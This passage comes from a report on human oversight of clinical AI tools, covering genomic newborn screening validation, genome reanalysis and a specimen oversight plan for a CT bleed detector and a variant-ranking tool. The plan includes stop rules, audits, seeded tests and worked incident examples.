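The validation also compared ways of choosing which variants the analyst reviews. Emedgene's AI list missed a well-known disease-causing variant in the gene *C2*. About 1.1 per cent of gene copies in the general population carry this variant, and such software normally treats common variants as harmless. The laboratory's own filter for variants on both copies of a gene also missed it, because that filter discards any variant with a frequency above 1 per cent. A third filter caught it because it accepts known disease-causing variants with frequencies up to 5 per cent.

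The AI list and the first filter were separate tools, but they failed together because they treated frequency similarly. An independent filter should therefore use different criteria to discard variants. The same applies in Pittsburgh, where a preset bin can't recover a variant that the quality filter has removed.

NewbornsInSA also ran the data through VariantGrid, a program the laboratory had developed. VariantGrid found all the known small variants, including the one in *C2*, but could not handle deletions. Two children had deletions in *SMN1*, which cause spinal muscular atrophy, and these appeared only in a file from a specialised detection program. If someone forgot to load that file, neither Emedgene nor VariantGrid would show the deletions, so the laboratory should make the script stop if the file is missing.

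The AI list could also include findings that the study does not report. It flagged a single harmful variant in *BRCA2*, which raises the risk of breast cancer in adulthood, but the study reports only babies with harmful variants in both copies of that gene. The laboratory's own filters had removed the variant. A similar variant later turned up in a screened baby, and the clinical team decided to tell the parents, who took it well and sought tests for themselves.

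### The first 100 babies

Recruitment began in June 2024. For the first 100 babies, staff reviewed every case manually while the script ran in parallel, so the laboratory could compare the two before relying on the script. Manual review produced 5 "high chance" and 95 "low chance" results. Of those 95, the script also labelled 53 "low chance" and sent the other 42 for review, along with all 5 "high chance" cases.

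One of the five babies had a variant linked to a dangerous heart rhythm, and an electrocardiogram confirmed the abnormality. Another had a variant that makes certain antibiotics likely to cause deafness, so staff put an alert in the baby's medical record. A third had a variant linked to a metabolic disease but was already being treated, because the standard bloodspot test, which measures chemicals in the blood, had found the disease first.

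Reviewers sometimes had to rely on assumptions. One baby had two variants in the gene for biotinidase deficiency, which a child develops only if both copies of the gene are faulty. These two variants commonly occur on the same copy, so the team assumed the other copy worked and issued a "low chance" result. Samples from the parents could have shown whether the variants were on the same copy, but the study did not have them.

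Parallel review reveals only where the script and staff disagree, so it misses cases that both get wrong. Follow-up therefore has to cover the babies staff cleared as well as those the script cleared.

### What 31 correct labels prove

The script sent all 31 known positives for review, but a script that misses one positive in twenty could easily do the same by luck. Let $p$ be the share of positives that it misses in the long run. The chance of no misses among $n$ independent positives is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

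$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it, when $n$ is above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. For 31 positives it gives an upper limit of 9.7 per cent, and the exact equation gives 9.2. The script may miss far fewer, but this test can't rule out that it misses nearly one positive in ten.

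The whole process, including the analyst, had one miss in 31, an observed rate of 3 per cent. The same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent.

Chowdhury and colleagues expect 2 to 3 per cent of babies to have a reportable finding. At 2.5 per cent, or 250 babies in every 10,000, the limits would have the following effects.

| Positives tested without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Babies missed per 10,000 screened, at that rate |
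|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9.7% | 24 |
| 60 | 5% | 12 or 13 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 or 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

The 53 babies whom the script cleared provide weaker evidence. Manual review found nothing reportable in any of them, so by the rule of three up to 5.7 per cent of "low chance" babies could have a reportable finding. Because 5 per cent of all the babies had one, these 53 cases alone can't show that "low chance" babies are less likely than average to have one.

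### When parallel review could end

*Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening* reports that most newborn genome studies combine an automated pipeline with manual review, but differ in how many variants people read. Full review of every baby would be hard to sustain in a national programme. In the Australian study, classifying a single variant could take from minutes to several hours. Chowdhury and colleagues chose to have the analyst concentrate on flagged cases. The published tests are weak evidence for abandoning full review, though the study's standard bloodspot screening reduces the risk for the conditions it covers.

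A laboratory should first decide how many misses it can accept. If the limit is one missed positive in a hundred, the script has to flag about 300 positives without missing any to show it meets that limit. At the expected yield, finding that many positives would take 10,000 to 15,000 babies. England's Generation Study aims to recruit 100,000, which should be enough, but its results would apply to its own software and gene list.

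Stored blood spots from children with a diagnosis would provide positives much faster. But their variants may already be in ClinVar, and the script flags such entries directly, so this test could be easier than daily work. The laboratory should therefore count results separately for variants new to ClinVar, for deletions, and for genes with near-identical copies. Results from two *SMN1* deletions would be very little evidence of how well the script handles deletions in general.

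During parallel review, the analyst shouldn't know the script's label until she has recorded her own decision. Knowing beforehand that the label was "low chance" could make her less attentive, and her agreement would then be weak evidence that the script was right.

The laboratory also needs evidence from outside the genome data. In *Analytical Validation of a Genomic Newborn Screening Workflow*, the BabyDetect project adjusted its filters after reviewing its early cohorts and comparing them with conventional screening. Such a comparison can reveal cases that both the script and the analyst missed. But the standard Australian test covers just over 30 conditions, so the study would have to search hospital records for later diagnoses to check most of its 613 genes.

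After parallel review ends, a random check of "low chance" babies would still catch a serious breakdown but would be a weak test for rare misses. Suppose the script clears 5,300 of 10,000 babies, and staff review 530 of those (a tenth) without finding anything. By the rule of three, up to 0.57 per cent of the cleared babies, or about 30, could still have a finding. Rerunning all the stored positives after every update would be a more sensitive test of the script. Chowdhury and colleagues plan to tighten its criteria over time, and each change could exclude a variant that the validated version would have flagged.

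### Reanalysis in Boston

Boston Children's Hospital uses software in a third way, to reanalyze old data from patients whose first test reported no variant or whose earlier results were not available in usable form. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,144 such patients. A neural network scored 62,637 variants, and people saw only those scoring at least 0.5.

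| Step | Variants left | Patients left | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 310 | 253 | |
| Bioinformatician | 57 | 53 | 5 minutes per variant |
| Genetic counsellor or variant curator | 45 | 42 | 3 minutes per variant |

The reviewers then spent about 20 minutes per patient writing a report for the clinician who knew the patient best. These steps add up to about 43 hours of staff time for all 2,144 patients, little more than the 20 to 40 hours that one full exome analysis can take. The clinicians strongly suspected that the variant had caused the disease in 33 of the 42 patients. Patients learn of a specific variant only after a clinical laboratory has confirmed it. When the paper appeared, one patient had received a report of a disease-causing variant, five had received reports of uncertain variants, and 15 cases were still in progress.

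The low workload comes with more missed variants. In tests, the network flagged 83 per cent of the disease-causing variants that the original laboratory had reported, and only 32 per cent of the uncertain ones. These rates would be poor for a first test but are easier to accept in a second search, because a patient whose variant the network misses is no worse off than before, provided that nobody treats the lack of a flag as a new negative result.

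The workflow also needs a clinician to receive the report. In 24 of the 42 cases, the hospital had to find a new clinician because of staff turnover, and five patients were lost to follow-up.

### Where people can still intervene

| | Pittsburgh | South Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | The order in which the analyst reads variants | Whether an analyst needs to read a baby's variants | Which variants people see |
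| First human check | Genomic analyst | Analyst, for babies labelled "for review" | Bioinformatician |
| Last check before the family hears | Genetic counsellor and laboratory director | Clinical team, for possible "high chance" results | Treating clinician, then a clinical laboratory |
| Other ways to find a missed variant | Preset bins, search of a single gene | Second program, filter for known variants | Reanalysis at a clinician's request |
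| Fallback tests | Second laboratory method, parental samples | Standard bloodspot screening | Confirmation by a clinical laboratory |

Most fallback tests in the table can only correct a false alarm, because they start from a variant that someone has already selected. Sanger sequencing in Pittsburgh and confirmation in Boston both work this way. The Australian bloodspot test can also find a child whom the genome analysis missed, because every baby in the programme is tested and the test doesn't rely on the genome analysis.

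Sign-out has a similar limit. The Pittsburgh director can reject a weak variant but can't notice one that nobody selected. If the file also listed the symptom terms, the filters staff had run and any relevant genes the test had read poorly, she could use that information to ask for another search before signing a negative report.

In South Australia, a clinical team discusses possible "high chance" findings before the laboratory reports them, but the published workflow doesn't name anyone who approves the "low chance" results that the script assigns. If nobody reads these cases individually, the laboratory is in effect signing them out when it approves the script. That approval should name the exact version of the script and the person who can withdraw it, because a single fault could affect every baby the script has cleared.

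## A specimen oversight plan for two tools

One line of an oversight plan names the approved version of a tool and the person who can withdraw it. The specimen below fills in the other lines for two invented workplaces. A hospital with ten radiologists runs a bleed detector on 12,000 head CT scans a year, and a laboratory with six analysts uses variant-ranking software on 600 exomes a year. All numbers, times and limits are illustrative.

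### The template

The specimen plan starts from the template that Gaube and colleagues developed from their framework. Of its twelve parts, the first four describe the task and the other eight describe its oversight. The right-hand column of the table gives shortened versions of the entries for case-level oversight in their head CT example.

| Part | What to write down | Head CT example |
|---|---|---|
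| Task | Goals, risks, outcomes | Find bleeds and other urgent findings in time; avoid missed findings and failed communication |
| AI system | Function, inputs, outputs, autonomy, weaknesses | Flags and scores; weak on images with motion, calcium or changes after surgery |
| People doing the task | Skills, discretion, responsibilities | Radiologists, who can accept or ignore the output |
| Organisation of the task | Reporting lines, rules, procedures | Stroke pathways, on-call rotas, outsourced reading |
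| Oversight task | Purpose, goals, risks | Catch wrong outputs for one patient, despite automation bias and alert fatigue |
| Oversight technology | Functions, signals, failure modes | Highlighted regions and confidence scores, which can mislead |
| Oversight personnel | Competence, authority, duties | Reporting radiologists, with authority to override |
| Oversight organisation | Team, procedures, reporting routes, constraints | Immediate reports of discrepancies; time pressure and interruptions |
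| Monitor | Signals, their interpretation, frequency | Compare the output with the images, continuously |
| Assess risk | How to judge the danger | Weigh the likelihood and severity of harm |
| Decide | Decision rules and documentation | Radiologist's judgement, with set rules for critical findings |
| Intervene | Types of action and their timing | Override, second opinion, urgent escalation |

A complete plan would repeat the eight oversight parts for case-level, system-level and compliance oversight, which makes 28 entries. Gaube and colleagues don't expect every user to complete all of them. A hospital can concentrate on the levels it is responsible for and leave regulatory work to the regulator.

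When the team tried the template on hiring software, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each could assume the other was dealing with a problem. The specimen therefore gives each duty to one role and names a deputy.

The specimen adds separate fields for deputies, response times, work during downtime and restarting a tool, which the template lacks. The head CT example lets senior staff suspend the software but sets no conditions for switching it back on.

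### Intended use and people

| | CT bleed detector | Variant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Mark suspected bleeds on adult head CTs and move marked scans up the reading list | Rank small variants in exomes from children with unexplained seizures or delayed development |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18; scans with contrast dye; scans after brain surgery. After endovascular stroke treatment, marks do not change the reading order | Large deletions and duplications; genes with near-identical copies; samples without symptom terms |
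| Checks each case | Reporting radiologist; deputy: on-call radiologist | Genomic analyst; deputy: second analyst on the rota |
| Leads system-level oversight | Head of neuroradiology; deputy: senior radiologist on duty | Lead analyst; deputy: senior genomic scientist |
| Maintains the software | Imaging systems manager; deputy: on-call IT engineer | Bioinformatician; deputy: laboratory IT manager |
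| Approves use | Clinical safety officer; deputy: medical director | Laboratory director; deputy: deputy director |

The working copy would also list names and telephone numbers.

Excluding scans taken after endovascular treatment, in which doctors remove a clot through a blood vessel, needs some thought. In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, the software marked a bleed on 46 of 298 scans that had none (15.4 per cent), while routine reports did so on 11 (3.7 per cent). These false marks mostly appeared where dark, damaged brain tissue lay beside tissue of normal density. However, the software missed 8 of the 197 bleeds and the routine reports missed 16, so hiding the software's results altogether could leave some patients' bleeds undiagnosed. The specimen plan lets the radiologist see the mark after her own reading, if the supplier's instructions permit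 this use.

Gaube and colleagues note that outside radiologists who cover the night may use different AI software from the hospital's. The hospital should require them to record which product and version they used, or its figures will combine results from different tools.

### From the input to the signed report

| | CT bleed detector | Variant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool runs | Radiographer checks that the scan fits the intended use | Genetic counsellor compares the symptom terms with the clinical notes |
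| At the output | Radiologist records her own reading, then opens the result | Analyst reviews the ranked variants, then searches outside the ranking with preset filters |
| Before release | Radiologist confirms or changes her reading and signs | Director checks the variants, terms and filters before sign-out |
| Grounds for override | Calcium, tumour or an image fault explains the mark; a bleed is visible without a mark | The gene does not fit the illness; the software used the wrong transcript or counted evidence twice; a filter found a better candidate |
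| Doubtful case | Second radiologist within 15 minutes | Second analyst within 2 working days, then the director within 5 |
| Urgent finding | Call the treating doctor within 10 minutes; call the deputy if nobody answers within 5 | Call the ordering clinician the same day |
| Suspected fault in the tool | Tell the head of neuroradiology within 30 minutes; try the deputy after 10 more | Tell the lead analyst the same day and the director within one working day |
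| Protected time | Full reading time for unmarked scans; 5 hours a month for audit | 45 minutes per exome for terms, filters and records; 20 hours a month for audit |

The listed grounds for override are examples, and staff may override for any clinical reason. A closed list would encourage staff to choose the nearest available reason, which would make the records less useful.

If a result arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, it goes to the duty radiologist's list, and the duty radiologist has 30 minutes to compare it with the report.

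Radiologists get two hours of training before they first use the detector, including practice on scans with missed bleeds, and radiographers get 30 minutes on exclusions and failed analyses. Analysts get four hours, including practice on variants that the software ranked too low. Everyone repeats the training yearly. Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues also wanted to exchange experiences with other overseers, so the monthly review in both workplaces includes a few recent overrides for discussion.

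### Stopping, restarting and updating

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) has announced guidance for imaging departments that covers an inventory of AI tools and their versions, local tests before use, and "stop rules", which set in advance the conditions under which a department will suspend a tool. In the specimen plan, one person can stop the tool but two must agree to restart it, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to correct than a fault that continues.

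| | CT bleed detector | Variant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once if | A result appears under the wrong patient, or two obvious bleeds go unmarked within a week | A known disease-causing variant disappears from the reviewed groups without explanation |
| Who can stop it | Head of neuroradiology or deputy; at night, the duty radiologist | Director or deputy; any analyst can hold a report |
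| Safe state | Reading list returns to clinical urgency and arrival time; duty radiologist looks through all waiting scans | Staff hold unreleased reports that relied on the ranking |
| Fallback | Radiologists read without the tool; a second radiologist comes in if emergency scans wait over 60 minutes | Previous validated version, or filters and gene panels; director tells clinicians about delays over two weeks |
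| Who can restart it | Head of neuroradiology and clinical safety officer together | Director and lead analyst together |
| Before a new version | Run old and new versions on 300 stored scans | Run old and new versions on 100 solved cases |
| Review dates | Monthly; full review each January, and after any update, scanner change or serious incident | Monthly; full review each January, and after any update, new sequencing method or serious incident |

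The fallback needs staff as well as instructions. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging tools that it developed. One outlines arteries in the head and neck for three-dimensional models. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

The most useful way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same scans, as Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) did with 2,960 head CTs in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*. Staff should review every case in which the result changed, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still miss bleeds that the old one found.

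Automatic alarms can support the stop rules. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes the use of statistical limits to define a normal range. Suppose the hospital's detector performs like one of the three in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, which found 264 of 283 bleeds and falsely marked 60 of 788 other scans. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the detector will mark about 16 per cent of the hospital's 231 scans a week, or 37. Three standard deviations either side give

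$$37 \pm 3\sqrt{231 \times 0.16 \times 0.84} \approx 37 \pm 17$$

so fewer than 20 or more than 54 marks in a week should prompt an investigation. This catches a breakdown but can miss a serious decline. If the detector's sensitivity fell from 93 to 60 per cent, it would still mark about 30 scans a week, well within the limits.

A change in the mix of patients can also trigger the alarm when the software is working properly. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that bleeds appear on roughly 30 per cent of emergency head CTs at the authors' institution, 15 per cent of inpatient scans and 5 per cent of outpatient scans. The same detector would flag about a third of the emergency scans and an eighth of the outpatient scans, so each group needs its own limits.

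### The record of one case

A useful record shows what the person thought before seeing the output, what the tool displayed, and what happened afterwards. Here is an example record for each tool.

| Field | Head CT | Exome |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | 3.2 | 7.1, with the date of its variant database |
| Input | Scanner A, 1 mm slices, no contrast dye | Sequence file, six symptom terms, no parental samples |
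| Output shown | "Analysis complete, nothing found" | Variant ranked 41st, in the "candidate" group |
| Time | Result arrived 14:06; own reading 14:11; result opened 14:12; report signed 14:15 | Ranking 3 March; own classification 9 March; sign-out 16 March |
| Own reading | Thin bleed on the left | Likely pathogenic, 6 points |
| Final decision | Bleed reported | Variant reported as likely pathogenic |
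| Reason for override | Bleed visible on four slices | Gene fits the illness closely; a missing symptom term lowered the rank |
| Follow-up | Repeat scan next day confirmed the bleed | Second method confirmed the variant; parental tests due in April |

The times show that the radiologist reached her own conclusion before she opened the result. An analyst can't be independent in quite the same way, because the software sets the order in which she sees the variants, but she can still classify a variant before she looks at the software's suggested class.

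Imaging systems can store part of this record in a standard form. IHE, a group that develops standards for connecting health software, has a standard called *AI Results* for storing and displaying the tool's output. Its newer standard, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), covers a person's assessment of that output. An assessor can accept a result, modify it, reject it, add a finding that the tool missed, or record that she was unable to assess it. A separate status marks results that nobody assessed, so a department need not count them as accepted.

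AIRA also stores the name of the person responsible for the verdict. The archive hides rejected results from ordinary users but keeps them available for quality checks. If a second person reassesses the result, her name replaces the first on the new version, so an investigator needs the older version to see who changed what. The standard is still at the trial stage, does not define how to check a result, and applies only to imaging files.

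Even a large hospital may have incomplete records. Mayo Clinic captures a formal "accept", "rework" or "reject" for only four of its 17 tools. Staff review the output of the others, but the system usually doesn't store their verdicts. Recorded clicks can also be misleading. Cook and colleagues traced an unexpected rise in recorded interactions to a new user who had been responding to results from a tool they didn't need.

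The patient record can supply later scans, operations and return visits. In a laboratory, the information system usually holds the sample's history and the sign-out, while the ranking and settings stay in the variant software. The laboratory should save a copy of the ranked list with each report, because the same file may produce a different ranking after a database update.

### Why an override rate proves little

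Suppose two teams each handle 10,000 cases, and the tool is wrong in 500 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 300 | 100 |
| Right outputs overruled | 190 | 390 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong final decisions | 390 | 790 |

Both teams have 490 overrides, but Team A reduces wrong decisions from 500 to 390, while Team B increases them to 790. Team B's patients would have been better off if nobody had checked the output. A manager who saw only the override rate would rate the teams as equal.

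Reviewing the overrides themselves helps, because it shows that about 61 per cent of Team A's were right, compared with 20 per cent of Team B's. But it misses the errors that staff accepted, which are the most likely to harm a patient unnoticed.

Comparing the tool with the final reports has the same weakness. If the radiologist and the software both miss a bleed, the case counts as agreement. ACR's Assess-AI registry makes this comparison by using a language model to extract findings from radiology reports and checking them against the AI results. According to ACR, participating sites receive their agreement rates and national benchmarks. This can reveal a sudden change and takes little staff time.

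A checklist is even weaker evidence that people catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, suggest possible items such as whether the overseer has received training and whether a stop button exists. Both teams could pass a checklist like this. The alternative is to test whether overseers detect wrong outputs. This takes expertise and time, and there is no agreed interval for repeating the tests. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They also warn that almost any arrangement can look justified in hindsight, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before a test.

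### A seeded test and its uncertainty

The specimen hospital tests its radiologists twice a year and after major updates. It runs the tests on a training workstation because an error planted in the live reading list could delay treatment or end up in a patient's record.

Each of the ten radiologists reads 30 old scans with the detector's output showing. Five scans contain an unmarked bleed, three have a false mark and 22 have correct outputs. No two radiologists read the same scan, so the test includes 50 unmarked bleeds. Where possible, the hospital uses real errors, since artificial ones may be too easy to spot. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* illustrates some suitable cases, including a small bleed under the skull's lining that a radiologist had left out of the report.

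Suppose the radiologists find 40 of the 50 unmarked bleeds, or 80 per cent. With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 0.67 \text{ to } 0.89$$

If the hospital's minimum is 75 per cent, the result can't show whether the department meets it. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 250 unmarked bleeds. Even with a perfect score on 50, the true miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent, by the rule of three.

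The hospital can still learn from the ten misses. If seven of them are thin bleeds along the skull, the next training session should cover those. The hospital should not use the results to rank individual radiologists, because the 95 per cent confidence interval on the detection rate of someone who finds four out of five runs from 38 to 96 per cent.

The test should also count how often staff overrule correct outputs, or a team could score well by overruling every output. The hospital can test whether the missing marks caused the misses by having other radiologists read the same scans without the detector. If they found 45 of the 50 bleeds, the difference of ten percentage points could still be due to chance, so the hospital would need to combine results from several rounds.

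The interval allows only for chance, and not for the extra alertness of radiologists who know that they are taking a test.

The laboratory can run a similar test with exomes from solved cases, after someone has lowered the causal variant's rank or removed an important symptom term. Even a shortened case takes about three hours, so the laboratory runs only 12 a year. If analysts find the variant in 10 of them, the interval for the detection rate is 55 to 95 per cent. The laboratory would need several years of results to estimate the rate with much precision.

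### Blinded audits and later outcomes

Seeded tests measure what people can do under test conditions, so the plan also includes an audit of agreed negatives, the real scans that both the detector and the first radiologist called negative. Each month a second radiologist re-reads 100 of these scans, chosen at random, without seeing the detector's result or the original report. The organiser mixes in ten scans with known bleeds so that she cannot assume every scan is normal.

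In the two-team example, 2.1 per cent of Team A's agreed cases contain errors, compared with 4.2 per cent of Team B's. An audit of 100 agreed cases from each team would find about two errors for Team A and four for Team B, and chance could easily reverse the order. With 1,200 cases from each team, the expected totals are 25 and 50, a much clearer difference.

The hospital needs to audit a random sample of cases, even though auditing only those that another AI program questions would save time and find some errors quickly. Fang and colleagues tested a similar approach, using five additional models to check a commercial bleed detector. In 868 of their 2,919 scans, all six programs found no bleed, but 21 of those scans contained one. An audit limited to disagreements would have missed all 21.

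*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* also recommends re-reading a random sample of the X-rays that software would report without a radiologist. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

In the specimen laboratory, a second analyst reanalyses one negative exome a month without the software's ranking. Each reanalysis takes 20 hours, so the laboratory has time for only 12 a year. That is too few to measure a low miss rate, but finding even one missed diagnosis could reveal a faulty filter.

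Later outcomes can reveal errors that everyone missed at the time. The hospital searches its records each month for patients who returned with a brain bleed within 30 days of a negative scan, and a radiologist reviews the original images. Some of these bleeds will be new, and patients who go to another hospital won't appear in the search. The laboratory asks clinicians after 12 and 24 months whether another test has found a cause.

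### An incident at the hospital

On a Friday evening, an engineer updates one of the hospital's two CT scanners and changes the name of an image series. As a result, the detector receives 5 mm slices instead of the 1 mm slices it needs. A similar change at Mayo Clinic stopped images from reaching a tool for mapping nerve pathways, and staff noticed when its weekly count fell to zero. The detector in this example keeps producing results, so its count looks normal.

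1. **Monday, 11:20.** A radiologist reports an obvious bleed that the detector did not mark, calls the treating doctor and records the miss.
2. **Tuesday, 14:10.** A colleague finds a second obvious bleed without a mark. She calls the treating doctor, then tells the head of neuroradiology at 14:20.
3. **14:35.** He suspends the detector on both scanners, because he does not yet know the cause. The imaging systems manager restores the usual reading order, and the duty radiologist looks through the waiting scans for bleeds.
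4. **15:30.** The manager finds the changed series name and lists the 62 scans affected since Friday. Radiologists had reported 52 of these as normal after the detector left them unmarked.
5. **17:30.** Two radiologists finish re-reading the 52 scans. They find one small bleed, in a woman who went home on Sunday.
6. **17:40.** An emergency doctor calls her and arranges her return by ambulance. If she had not answered two calls within 15 minutes, he would have tried her emergency contact and then asked the ambulance service to visit her.
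7. **18:15.** The head of neuroradiology calls the supplier and sends the software version, the scanner settings and anonymised examples. The patient safety office makes the reports that the law requires.

The woman has a repeat scan that evening, and a doctor explains the error to her. Her record now includes the original result, the second reading and the time of the call.

On Wednesday the manager corrects the series name and adds a check that rejects slices of the wrong thickness. Staff rerun the 62 scans and the 300 stored ones. The detector then runs for two days with its results hidden from the radiologists reading the scans. The head of neuroradiology and the clinical safety officer compare its output with the radiologists' reports and approve the restart the following Monday. For the next month, the hospital doubles its audit of scans from the affected scanner.

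### An incident at the laboratory

Three weeks after the laboratory installs version 7.2 of its ranking software, an analyst is working on the exome of a boy with seizures. A preset filter shows her a known disease-causing variant that the software placed outside both the "most likely" and "candidate" groups. The software used a transcript in which the variant does not change the protein.

She tells the lead analyst that afternoon. He finds the same error in a stored case, so a mistake in the boy's file is unlikely to be the cause. The laboratory director suspends version 7.2 the same day and holds nine finished reports. Analysts return to version 7.1, which the bioinformatician has kept available.

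The next day, the bioinformatician reruns the 35 exomes that the laboratory has reported since the update. She lists every variant that moved into or out of the reviewed groups, including those in children who had received a diagnosis, because the new version could also have ranked a harmless variant too high. Two analysts take four working days to review the list. They find that one girl whose report listed no cause has a likely pathogenic variant in an epilepsy gene.

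The finding may affect which seizure drugs she should take, so the director calls her neurologist immediately and explains that confirmation is pending. When a second laboratory method confirms the variant, the director issues a corrected report. The neurologist invites the family to an appointment, and the laboratory keeps the incident open until he confirms that they have received the result. If he had left the hospital, the report would have gone to the neurology department, the second recipient named in the plan.

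The lead analyst sends the supplier the version number, settings, variant and transcript within one working day and asks whether other laboratories have the same problem. The supplier later provides version 7.3.

Version 7.2 had passed the laboratory's test on 100 solved cases because none of them contained this kind of variant. The bioinformatician adds the boy's and the girl's cases to the test before running it on version 7.3. The director and lead analyst approve a restart only after every known variant has appeared in the groups that people review. Analysts also run the next 20 exomes through both versions.

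### The cost in staff hours

A department might reasonably object that this checking takes more time than the tool saves. The estimate below gives the hours of checking per year for the two specimen workplaces. It leaves out the radiologist's ordinary reading of each scan, which she would do even without the detector.

| Work | CT bleed detector | Variant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and records for each case | 22 | 450 |
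| Blinded audits | 60 | 240 |
| Seeded tests | 50 | 36 |
| Weekly counts and monthly reviews | 49 | 49 |
| Training | 30 | 24 |
| Tests of new versions | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents and yearly review | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 251 | 849 |

The detector's errors also take time. The reading-time study cited in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found delays of 65 seconds for scans with a miss and 74 seconds for scans with a false alarm. At the error rates used for the weekly limits, these delays add about 18 hours a year, bringing the total to 269 hours, or about 80 seconds per scan.

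The objection is therefore probably right about the bleed detector if saving staff time is the only benefit that counts. A radiologist who still reads every scan in full is unlikely to save 80 seconds on each. The hospital spends 269 hours a year to find some bleeds sooner and perhaps catch a few that a radiologist would miss. If its own figures show neither benefit, it should stop using the detector, because cutting the audit would only hide the problem.

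The laboratory spends about 85 minutes of oversight on each exome, which is 4 to 7 per cent of the 20 to 40 hours that a full analysis can take. Ranking software could plausibly save more than that. The laboratory could check this before adopting the plan by timing 20 analyses with the software and 20 without it.

Size matters more for the hospital, because most of its oversight hours stay the same however many scans it performs. With 3,000 scans a year instead of 12,000, oversight time would rise to nearly five minutes per scan. Several small hospitals with the same detector could share seeded cases, version tests and auditors. Each would still need its own scanner setting checks and person with the power to stop the tool.
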